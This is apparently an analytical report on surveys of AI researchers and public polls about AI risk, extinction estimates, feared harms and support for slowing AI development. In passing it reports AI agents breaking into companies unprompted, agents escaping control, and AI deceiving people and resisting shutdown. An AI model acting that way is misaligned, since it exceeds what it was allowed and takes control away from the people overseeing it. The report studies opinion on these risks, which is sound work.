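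That conclusion goes too far. Imagine a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, probably decades from now, and has no idea how to prevent it. She is also almost certain that criminals will use cloned voices to rob people this year. She would tell Grace that the chance of extinction is 5%, and tell the UCL team that her greatest worry is misuse. If 97% of researchers were like her and the other 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, both teams would get the results they published.

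People often worry most about harms that are likely, close, or within their power to prevent. She could therefore worry more about voice fraud than about a 5% chance that AI kills all eight billion people, even though that chance amounts to an average loss of 400 million lives, far more than voice fraud could cause. Respondents to the UCL question had to decide for themselves what "most worries you" meant, and neither of her answers would show whether she wanted AI to slow down.

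*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) supports part of each side's case. In a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But the experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The UCL team warns that a median can hide such a division. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main arguments that AI is dangerous, which holds that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

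#### Whether worried researchers were more likely to answer

Other critics suspect the survey was biased. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says the survey may have favoured an alarmist perspective. AI Impacts has ties to people who work on existential risk from AI, and the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also fund such work.

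Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that the team offered each participant $50 so that people without strong opinions would take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions annoyed them. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which is the best evidence against a large bias because enthusiasts for the subject did not produce that result.

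This does not rule out the opposite problem, that researchers who dismiss the danger ignored the survey. Among respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Only 15% of those invited responded, so if *x* is the corresponding share among everyone else, the share among all the researchers invited is

0.15 × 0.58 + 0.85*x*.

The median for everyone invited would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents saw at least a 5% chance of disaster, which is nine points lower than the share among respondents. With a gap of that size, nearly half of everyone invited would still see at least a 5% chance, so the profession as a whole would be far from dismissing the danger.

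Grace also argues that the UCL survey is more open to this kind of bias because its response rate was 4%. That figure counts only the answers that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed, while the 15% for Grace's survey counts everyone who entered any answer. Counting only people who reached the end, Grace's survey still had the higher rate, at 14% compared with 5.3%.

#### Whether 5% really means 5%

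People who rarely think about small probabilities may say 5% when they mean something far smaller. In a study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses, college graduates' estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of almost a million when the questionnaire included examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning. If AI researchers reacted the same way, the headline figure would be almost meaningless.

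Grace thinks this is unlikely. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to give a whole number would presumably say 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought most about the subject, and who had probably had more practice with small probabilities, gave similar or slightly higher estimates. These are good reasons to doubt that the error is enormous, but testing the same examples on AI researchers would be more convincing.

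The two sides disagree less about what the numbers mean than their headlines suggest. Grace admits that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and that the survey can't separate literal extinction from a permanent loss of human power. Grace also says that AI researchers seem more concerned about other issues, much as the UCL team found. Grace thinks even rough guesses are useful because they disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction. The survey supports that conclusion well, but it can't show that AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity.

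### The survey that is missing

All four of the main studies collected their answers before 2026.

| Study | When researchers answered | Most relevant subject |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Preferred speed; chance of catastrophe |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Greatest worry |
| AAAI | Between summer 2024 and spring 2025 | Whether and how to pursue AGI |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | Automated AI research |

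Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) already noted that the UCL survey predated reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. None of the four could record how researchers reacted to Claude Mythos, the attack on Hugging Face or OpenAI's pauses.

More recent surveys cover different questions. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts, who judged AI a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector. The university published it in June, before the Hugging Face attack. The university calls the participants AI risk experts, so they may be more worried than AI researchers in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted when governments would restrict AI models, which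 doesn't show whether they wanted those restrictions.

Researchers can come to expect powerful AI sooner without becoming more afraid of it, so they have not necessarily become more worried since 2023. ChatGPT appeared between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date by which respondents saw an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

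A new survey would have to repeat the 2023 question about speed to show whether AI researchers now want a slowdown, with enough respondents from both companies and universities to compare the two. It could also ask whether they want to slow AI now or only prepare to do so. Until then, anyone who compares a 2026 public poll with researchers' 2023 answers risks mistaking three years of change for a disagreement between researchers and the public.

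*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 paper, proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and the best ways to address them. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but says the survey might uncover unexpected agreement between the two countries.

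## The risks that researchers and the public name

AI researchers and the public worry about many of the same harms, but researchers expect much greater benefits. The most detailed evidence comes from a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL), which repeated questions that pollsters had already asked the public. The survey is less useful for judging how seriously researchers take the loss of control that the 2026 appeals warned about.

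### The two surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues emailed a survey invitation and two reminders to 99,516 people chosen at random from their list of arXiv authors, and offered no payment. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and had a response rate of 7.6%. The team analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents who named a country, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China. Most respondents were men (81%), and 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The questionnaire was only in English.

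For the public's views of risks and benefits, the team used a survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), published as *Public awareness, opinions and expectations about artificial intelligence* (2023). The ONS surveyed 12,511 people aged 16 and over in Great Britain between July 26 and October 1, 2023, and weighted their answers to match the population. Jack Stilgoe, who later worked on the UCL survey, helped choose and design the questions.

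### Harms that worry both groups

Both surveys let people choose several possible harms from a list. Tech Brew gives the percentages for researchers, and ONS gives them for the public.

| Possible harm | Researchers, 2024 | British public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and fake news | 77% | 68% |
| Use of personal data without consent | 65% | 72% |
| Cybercrime | 59% | 60% |

The public and researchers had the same top three harms, although the public put the use of data first and researchers put misinformation first. The public's fourth was worse customer service, while researchers' was reduced social interaction, which 47% of them chose.

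The wording of the questions may partly explain that difference. ONS asked how AI could have a negative impact on "your life", while O'Donovan and colleagues asked about "people's lives". People asked about their own lives may remember a chatbot that could not fix a problem with their bank account, and may be less likely to consider how society could change.

The agreement on the top three is also partly due to the method, because researchers chose from a list written for the public. Both groups consider these harms real, but they might not have named the same ones without a list.

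Even so, the result casts doubt on the view that the public's fears come from ignorance. If ignorance were the main cause of the public's everyday worries, people who know the technology well should share fewer of them. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, found that researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, which explains people's concerns by their lack of knowledge. About 55% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 thought concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

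Researchers and the public also have similar views on training data. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 47% of academic researchers and 43% of industry researchers said AI companies should need the creator's explicit permission before training on a text or image. In a 2023 poll of the UK public, 37% said so, but 25% answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Leaving out the undecided, about half the public and half the academic researchers wanted explicit permission. A clearer difference is that researchers were less concerned than the public about whether AI systems can explain their decisions.

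### What worries researchers most

The UCL survey also included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which received 3,718 answers. After software produced unhelpful results, the team sorted the answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

The main worries fall roughly into three groups. Safety worries are about whether an AI system behaves as people intend, ethical worries are about whether its effects on people are fair and acceptable, and security worries are about attacks and deliberate abuse. The shares and descriptions in the table come from O'Donovan and colleagues, who did not use these three groups.

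| Group | Code | Share of answers | What the code covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Security | Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Security | Security | 1.2% | Security risks that AI creates or exposes |
| Ethics | Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Ethics | Impact on jobs | 7.1% | Lost work and fewer opportunities |
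| Ethics | Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes from algorithms |
| Safety | Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| Safety | Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |

Misuse is the hardest code to classify as accidental or deliberate harm. The word "incorrect" suggests an accident, but the team's example is an answer about a powerful tool in "the wrong hands". Karanam found that few respondents described a specific misuse or said who would be responsible. Misuse could include both a doctor trusting a chatbot's wrong diagnosis and a terrorist using a chatbot to design a virus.

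Misinformation is also ambiguous, since it could mean a chatbot's mistake, which is a safety problem, or a government's propaganda campaign, which is a security problem. The total for security is about 30% if it includes both misuse and misinformation and about 12% if it includes neither. These totals don't account for answers that received more than one code. The data therefore don't show which of the three groups worries researchers most.

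#### Why the shares are small

When a question asks for one worry, each worry gets a small share because people have to leave out nearly everything else that concerns them. In the same survey, 59% of researchers chose cybercrime from the list of harms, but only 1.2% of the open answers were coded as security and 0.9% as fraud. Some people who feared cybercrime probably wrote about malicious use instead, but misinformation also fell, from 77% on the list to 8.8% of the open answers.

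The 1.2% for cybercrime and the 3.4% for existential risk count only the researchers who put each risk first. Researchers who put another risk first may still care about these two.

Only 1.6% of answers to the open question concerned the speed of AI development, but when the survey asked about it directly, four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew. Those who disagreed do not necessarily support a pause, since they may be happy with the current pace.

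Allowing more choices makes the shares larger. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study of 272 experts that the University of Queensland announced in June, each expert could choose three of 24 risks as their top concerns for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. If everyone makes three choices from 24, the average share is

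3 / 24 = 12.5%.

If each person had made only one choice, the figure would be 4.2%. The UCL team's 50 published codes have an average share of about 2.7%. Existential risk was therefore slightly more common than the average code, but malicious use was three times as common.

#### Why splitting related worries matters

How important a worry appears also depends on how many codes it is split across. An answer about losing control of AI might count as existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) or disempowerment (1.0%). The share of answers that fit at least one of several codes must lie between the largest code's share and the sum of all their shares. That range is 4.0% to 7.4% for the first two codes and 4.0% to 12.0% for all five.

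O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The separate shares for those four codes add up to 26.8%, so few answers can have received more than one. If the five codes about advanced AI overlapped as little, about 11% of answers would fit at least one, slightly more than the share for malicious use.

That figure is a generous estimate. Alignment and existential risk are closely related, so they may have appeared together more often, and one answer under "advanced AI" called AGI "the most interesting one", which barely expresses a worry. The combined group would be less than half as large as the group about how people use AI. Worries about advanced AI were probably more common than the widely quoted 3%, but still a minority.

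### Differences among researchers

Bias was the main worry of 8% of women and 4% of men, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. If equal numbers of women and men had responded, the overall share would have been about 6% instead of 4.5%. The lower figure may accurately describe AI researchers, since most of them are men, but gender could explain part of any difference between researchers and the public. Nearly all respondents thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, and women felt this more strongly.

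Researchers also differed on whether AGI was inevitable; 51% believed it was and 24% did not. The survey did not define AGI or give a date by which it might arrive.

| Main worry | AGI is inevitable | AGI is not inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |

Most of this is unsurprising, because people who doubt AGI will arrive have less reason to fear it and more reason to be annoyed by those who promise it. But people who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Believing in powerful AI can make people both more hopeful and more afraid, which may be why some of the strongest warnings come from people who chose to build it.

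Researchers at companies were more likely than others to name hype (7% compared with 4%) or jobs (9% compared with 7%) as their main worry, and to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. Karanam points out that about 3% named existential risk in both academia and industry, which is evidence that company researchers are not generally more afraid of extinction than academics. However, "industry" included any company whose staff post papers on arXiv, so the result is weak evidence about the few frontier companies whose employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

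Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. O'Donovan and colleagues called a difference significant if one that large would arise less than 5% of the time when the groups did not really differ. Testing 50 codes against five characteristics would take 250 comparisons, and about 12 would pass by chance alone. The team tested selectively, so the number of comparisons was probably smaller. The gap in worries about hype between companies and other employers is very unlikely to be due to chance, because a gap that large would arise with a probability of only 0.00002 if there were no real difference. The two-point gap on jobs is much less certain.

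### Weighing risks against benefits

The two groups differ much more about whether AI is worth its risks.

| View of AI | Researchers, 2024 | British public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| More benefits than risks | 54% | 14% |
| Benefits and risks about equal | 33% | 43% |
| More risks than benefits | 9% | 28% |

Another 16% of the public did not know. Researchers who saw more benefits outnumbered those who saw more risks by six to one, while members of the public who saw more risks outnumbered those who saw more benefits by two to one. Sampling error or small changes in wording are unlikely to explain differences this large.

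One comparison in the UCL paper exaggerates the gap. O'Donovan and colleagues report that less than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But ONS had asked members of the public about their own lives. The share was 57% among people aged 70 and over, some of whom said they were retired and would have little use for AI. A retired person could give that answer and still believe that AI will help other people.

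A single question about the balance of risks and benefits also can't distinguish someone who expects AI to change very little from someone who expects both enormous benefits and enormous harm, since both might answer "about equal". In *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*, Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) avoided this problem by measuring risks and benefits separately. They compared 2,352 AI scientists at US institutions, surveyed in 2022, with members of the US public surveyed in 2020, and divided each group into five types. O'Donovan and colleagues report each type's share.

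| Type | Expected risks | Expected benefits | AI scientists | US public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive | Low | High | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | High | Low | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | Medium | Medium | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Scientists and the public were almost equally likely to expect high risks, at 50.4% and 46.5% respectively (the ambivalent and sceptical types combined). Scientists were much more likely to expect high benefits, at 61.5% compared with 25.6% of the public (the ambivalent and positive types combined).

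The scientists and the public gave similar ratings to two risks of AI. On a scale from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain), the scientists' average score for AI giving some people too much power was 5.2, and the public's was 5.1. Both groups averaged 4.6 for AI threatening personal liberties. The scientists thought AI was more likely to strengthen the US economy, with an average of 5.2 compared with the public's 3.7.

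These results also show that the 9% figure from the UCL survey is easy to misread. A researcher who thinks the benefits outweigh the risks may still think the risks are high, as about half of the scientists in the US survey did. Researchers who hold both views could reasonably support more safety work, outside inspection or a slowdown to protect the benefits they expect, or oppose a slowdown because it would delay those benefits.

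The US comparison covers two groups in the same country, but the surveys were two years apart. The UCL comparison has a shorter gap but compares researchers worldwide with the public of one country. Both found a much larger difference over benefits than over harms, so neither the gap in time nor the mix of countries is likely to fully explain this pattern.

### Whether researchers see AI as a normal technology

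O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to view AI as a "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The best evidence for this is that far more researchers wrote about how people would use AI than about superintelligence. This evidence is more convincing because the question was open-ended, and respondents were not given extinction or any other answer to choose from.

But Narayanan and Kapoor's view is a prediction about how fast AI will change society and whether people will keep control of it, and knowing a researcher's greatest worry is not enough to infer what that researcher predicts. Someone who fears that a terrorist will use AI to design a virus is worried about misuse, but also thinks AI may soon be extraordinarily powerful. In the survey, 51% of respondents said AGI is inevitable, which fits the conclusion only if they expect it to arrive slowly or remain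 easy to control. The survey did not ask them about this.

People who worry about misuse can also blame the creators of AI. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, two thirds of respondents thought creators should be accountable for their systems' effects. Respondents also named problems with the technology or the industry, such as systems that nobody can explain (3.8%), the concentration of power (3.9%) and development driven by profit (3.2%).

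The sample also makes the comparison with the British public less certain. The mix of countries probably matters little, since researchers in the UK answered much like the rest, but self-selection is harder to dismiss. The team assumes there was some, but it could have skewed the results in either direction, since a survey about values and responsibility might attract people who care about bias and jobs, or people who fear worse harms. Researchers may also understand terms such as "risk" more technically than the public does.

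*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) avoids one of these problems because 119 AI experts and 1,100 members of the public rated the same statements about what AI will do in ten years, such as that it "knows everything about me". According to PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, such gaps matter in practice because engineers who rely on their own optimistic assumptions may build systems that everyone else is forced to adapt to.

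The most serious limit of these answers is their age. Researchers responded two years before *Pacing the Frontier*, and the public responded a year before the researchers. People tend to name dangers they have recently heard about, and by September 2026 many more people had heard warnings of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes people outside AI companies increasingly hearing these warnings as a safety alarm, whereas researchers might treat a 10% chance of disaster as an expression of great uncertainty.

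Newer polls suggest that the public's general mood has not reversed. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025 again found that people saw both risks and benefits. In Britain, 24% thought AI was positive for humanity and 39% disagreed, according to King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*. The British survey ran from April 16 to 22, 2026, three months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

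Researchers' worries may have changed more. In 2024, only 1.2% of answers were coded as security concerns, and AI agents had not yet broken into companies on their own. A researcher who now names such an attack as their greatest worry could be worried about the stolen data, which is a security problem, or about agents attacking without being told to, which is a problem of alignment and control. To distinguish the two, a new survey would need a follow-up question about what respondents feared would happen and who or what would cause it.

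## What the public says about the pace of AI

Most Americans think AI is advancing too fast and want it to slow down, but far fewer want companies to stop developing it. The size of these majorities depends heavily on how the question is worded. The public's reasons for wanting a slowdown only partly match those in the practitioners' appeals.

### The polls

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. In each, 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The table adds two polls from May by YouGov (2026), one by Ipsos for Reuters, and a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute. Margins of error are in percentage points.

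| Sponsor and pollster | Dates | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (Bryson Gillette) | Sept 29–Oct 5, 2025 | 2,000 adults, ±2.2 | How superhuman AI should be developed, if at all | Never 30%; only once confirmed safe and controllable 34% |
| Fox News | Jan 23–26, 2026 | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence" is moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace | Too quickly 59%; right pace 33%; too slowly 6% |
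| The Economist (YouGov) | May 9–11, 2026 | 1,549 adult citizens, ±3.5 | Whether the pace of AI development is too fast, about right or too slow | Too fast 71%; about right 27%; too slow 2% |
| The Economist (YouGov) | May 29–June 1, 2026 | 1,604 adult citizens, ±3.5 | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | Too quickly 65%; right pace 22%; too slowly 1% |
| CBS News (YouGov) | Sept 16–18, 2026 | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | What US companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | Stop 12%; slow down 43%; keep the current pace 37%; speed up 7% |
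| Reuters (Ipsos) | Sept 17–20, 2026 | US adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | Good 55%; bad 13% |
| Quinnipiac University | Sept 24–27, 2026 | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | Whether US companies should stop or slow development of powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | Stop 30%; slow down 47%; current pace 14%; faster 5% |
| Associated Press and NORC | Sept 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | Too fast 64%; about right 27%; not fast enough 8% |
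| The Economist (YouGov) | Oct 2–5, 2026 | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | Too quickly 71%; right pace 21%; too slowly 1% |

Quinnipiac dials telephone numbers at random, and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruits its panel at random. YouGov's respondents are volunteers from an online panel. Both kinds of poll found majorities who said AI was moving too fast, so volunteers with unusual opinions can't fully explain this. The lowest figure, half of voters, comes from a September poll reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026).

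Nearly all of this evidence is American. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern after the September warnings, but people who become more worried about AI don't necessarily want to slow it down.

### Before and after the September appeals

The attack on Hugging Face and the executives' appeals do not seem to have changed the overall result much. In The Economist's three polls, 71%, 65% and 71% of respondents thought AI was advancing too fast. The answers to the early May question add up to 100%, which suggests it had no "not sure" option. YouGov (2026) described the question asked three weeks later as similar, not identical.

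Excluding undecided respondents, the shares in the three polls are 71%, 74% and 76%. That five-point rise is about the most that chance alone would usually produce between two samples of this size, and the October poll covered registered voters instead of all adult citizens. Even before these events, in 2023, 72% of respondents to a poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, preferred slowing AI down.

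Democrats and Republicans have moved apart, however.

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 64% | 54% | 10 |
| The Economist, early May | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| The Economist, late May | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| CBS News, September | 68% | 41% | 27 |
| AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The Economist, October | 82% | 59% | 23 |

The table shows the share of each party who said AI was moving too fast or, for CBS News, that companies should slow down or stop. The gap between the parties was 10 points or less in the three polls before President Trump rejected a slowdown on September 13, and more than 20 points in the three polls after. The margins of error are larger for each party than for the whole sample, and the questions differed, but these are unlikely to explain such a consistent change.

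The most likely explanation is that some voters took their party's side. Hendrix cites a Washington Post report that Democrats had begun to attack the administration's resistance to regulation. Even so, in both autumn polls that asked about the pace of AI, most Republicans said it was moving too fast.

#### Trust and expected harm

Opinions of AI itself have worsened more clearly than opinions of its pace, and much of that change came before the summer. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share rose to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and was 53% in September.

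Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but slightly higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20% in a year. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% over the same period, close to its 2023 level of 40%. Public opinion of AI had been improving until 2025, so the latest change reversed earlier gains.

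### How wording changes the answer

Polls have asked whether AI is moving "too fast", which is a judgement about the present, whether companies "should slow down", which is a preference about what happens next, and whether people support a specific policy, a ban until AI is proven safe. Someone might think AI is moving too fast but oppose a slowdown because China would continue. This may be why only 41% of Republicans supported slowing or stopping when CBS News asked what companies should do, while 54% to 68% said in other polls that AI was moving too fast.

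Support for slowing or stopping AI also depends on the conditions stated in the question. In polls about a week apart, CBS News and Quinnipiac both asked what US companies should do. Support for slowing or stopping was 55% in the CBS News poll, including 12% for stopping, and 77% in the Quinnipiac poll, including 30% for stopping. Quinnipiac's options for slowing and stopping included the words "until their safety can be evaluated", which give a reason for the delay and suggest that it will end.

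The 22-point difference between the totals is about five times the margin of error for comparing them, so it is too large to be due to chance. Factors other than wording may have contributed, since Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone and asked about "powerful AI systems" instead of research and development in general. A pollster could isolate the effect of wording by giving each version of the question to a random half of the same sample.

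Polls find the largest majorities for caution when they contrast it with something unattractive. *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast, 2025) describes a poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23% preferred rushing and risking mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

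Both results are weak evidence of support for a slowdown because nearly every AI company would also say it is careful. Six weeks after running the second poll, Fox News asked voters about the pace of AI, and 59% said it was too quick. If voters had not changed their minds in between, at least a fifth of them wanted careful development but did not think AI was moving too quickly.

Other questions measure something different, even though they look similar. In March, 51% told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected, but that answer doesn't show whether they were pleased or worried. A middle option can also change a result. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, which helps explain why it found fewer people expecting mostly harm than Quinnipiac did.

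### The survey on superhuman AI

The best-known figures on superintelligence come from a survey sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of adults thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was safe and controllable. For expert-level AI, which performs as well as skilled professionals across many tasks, 57% held one of these views, with 17% saying never and 40% wanting proof of safety first. Only 5% wanted companies to develop either kind as quickly as possible.

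Respondents read a description of each technology before answering. According to *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by Bryson Gillette, which ran the survey, the description of superhuman AI mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". It also said that many AI researchers believed superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Most people would need some explanation to answer such questions, but the sentence about timing makes the danger seem closer, and the survey had no comparison group that answered without it.

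The survey also asked people whether they supported each of several approaches, and they could support more than one. Support was 73% for slow, heavily regulated development and 64% for an immediate pause until AI was proven safe, so at least 37% must have supported both. More people supported regulating AI like software than supported the pause. People who work in AI or machine learning supported heavy regulation most, but 52% of them supported unrestricted development, more than in any other group. At least a few must have supported both, which suggests that some respondents agreed with whatever sounded reasonable.

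Bryson Gillette found that people who scored higher on its test of knowledge about AI's abilities were more worried. Among high scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. The test counted deceiving people and resisting shutdown among the things AI can already do, so people who already thought AI was dangerous would tend to score higher. People who described themselves as experts were more open to unrestricted development, so the survey doesn't show that knowledge in general makes people more cautious.

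#### Whether independent polls agree

Independent polls confirm that most Americans want more caution, but not that most want a ban. The option closest to a ban was "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll, which 30% chose even with a condition about safety. That question was about powerful AI, not superhuman AI, so one would expect lower support. In late May, YouGov asked about Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. 22% agreed and 50% disagreed.

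The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, found a larger majority for a prohibition. In its *The AI Safety Majority*, 82% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show it can be controlled. Respondents could only agree or disagree, whereas the Future of Life Institute's question offered several ways to proceed. A poll by a news organisation or university that offered those choices without the long description would better test support for the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

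### How the public compares with practitioners

Slowing down was the most popular choice in both polls that offered it, and is close to what Amodei requested in September. Between 12% and 30% chose stopping, which resembles the 2023 call for a pause. The third of AI researchers who preferred slower progress answered in 2023, so their share is not directly comparable.

*Pacing the Frontier* called for preparing for a slowdown that might never be needed, and none of the polls in the table tested support for that. Most people who want AI to slow down now would presumably want the government to have the means to slow it. Some of the 37% who told CBS News that they liked the current pace might agree, just as some of the statement's signers did.

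The public also seems less worried than Amodei or Trump about losing to China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% considered safe and responsible development more important than keeping the US ahead, and 23% disagreed, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). But the question included nothing about what falling behind might involve. Amodei fears permanent military inferiority to an authoritarian state, and respondents might have answered differently if they had that in mind.

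### Why people want a slower pace

The pollsters did not ask people who wanted a slowdown why they wanted one, so the reasons have to be inferred from other answers. The table compares the four most likely reasons with the practitioners' appeals.

| Possible reason | Evidence from the public | Where practitioners raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 79% expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years (Gallup) | The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement |
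| Data centres | 65% oppose one in their community (Quinnipiac, March) | None of the main appeals for a slowdown |
| Distrust of companies | 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (Quinnipiac, September) | The 2024 letter on the right to warn |
| Loss of control | About 80% say the government should make human control of AI a high priority (AP-NORC) | The pause letter, the superintelligence statement and *Pacing the Frontier* |

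Jobs and human control of AI seem to matter about equally to Americans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called each an extremely or very important priority for the government. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

Some evidence suggests that worry about jobs is not the main reason people think AI is moving too fast. In early May, adults under 30 were more worried than older people that AI would replace jobs they or their families relied on, with 60% somewhat or very worried. Yet only 64% of adults under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of people aged 65 and over, many of whom have retired. But by late September, AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older, so the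 pattern may not have lasted.

How many people say they fear losing control of AI depends on how pollsters describe the risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". That is over three times the share who had agreed in the spring with Yudkowsky's claim that everyone will die. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but unlikely could be concerned and still reject that claim. News of escaped AI agents may also have raised the later figure.

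In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. The 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers also emphasized misuse, while the 2026 appeals by company employees focus on AI advancing beyond human control.

These differences affect which policies would satisfy people. Ron Theusch, a truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job, and he imagined self-driving trucks running day and night. A slowdown in frontier training would not prevent that, and even the strict halt that Scher and colleagues propose would exempt self-driving cars. A person who thinks companies are hiding problems may care more about outside inspection than about the pace of development.

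The public and practitioners differ most over data centres. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their greatest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. Voters who worry most about electricity costs might be content with rapid AI progress if it didn't raise their bills.

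### Agreement, priority and the 2026 midterms

It costs nothing to agree with a pollster that AI should slow down. An election forces people to choose between candidates who also differ on prices, immigration and much else, so a popular position may win few votes. Suppose a share *p* of voters supports a slowdown, and a fraction *a* of them would switch to a candidate because of it. Among everyone else, a fraction *b* would switch away. The candidate's net gain, as a share of all voters, is

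*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*.

A candidate who backs a slowdown can lose votes overall even if 70% of voters support one. If only 2% of those supporters would switch to the candidate and 5% of the remaining 30% would switch away, the candidate gains 1.4% of voters and loses 1.5%.

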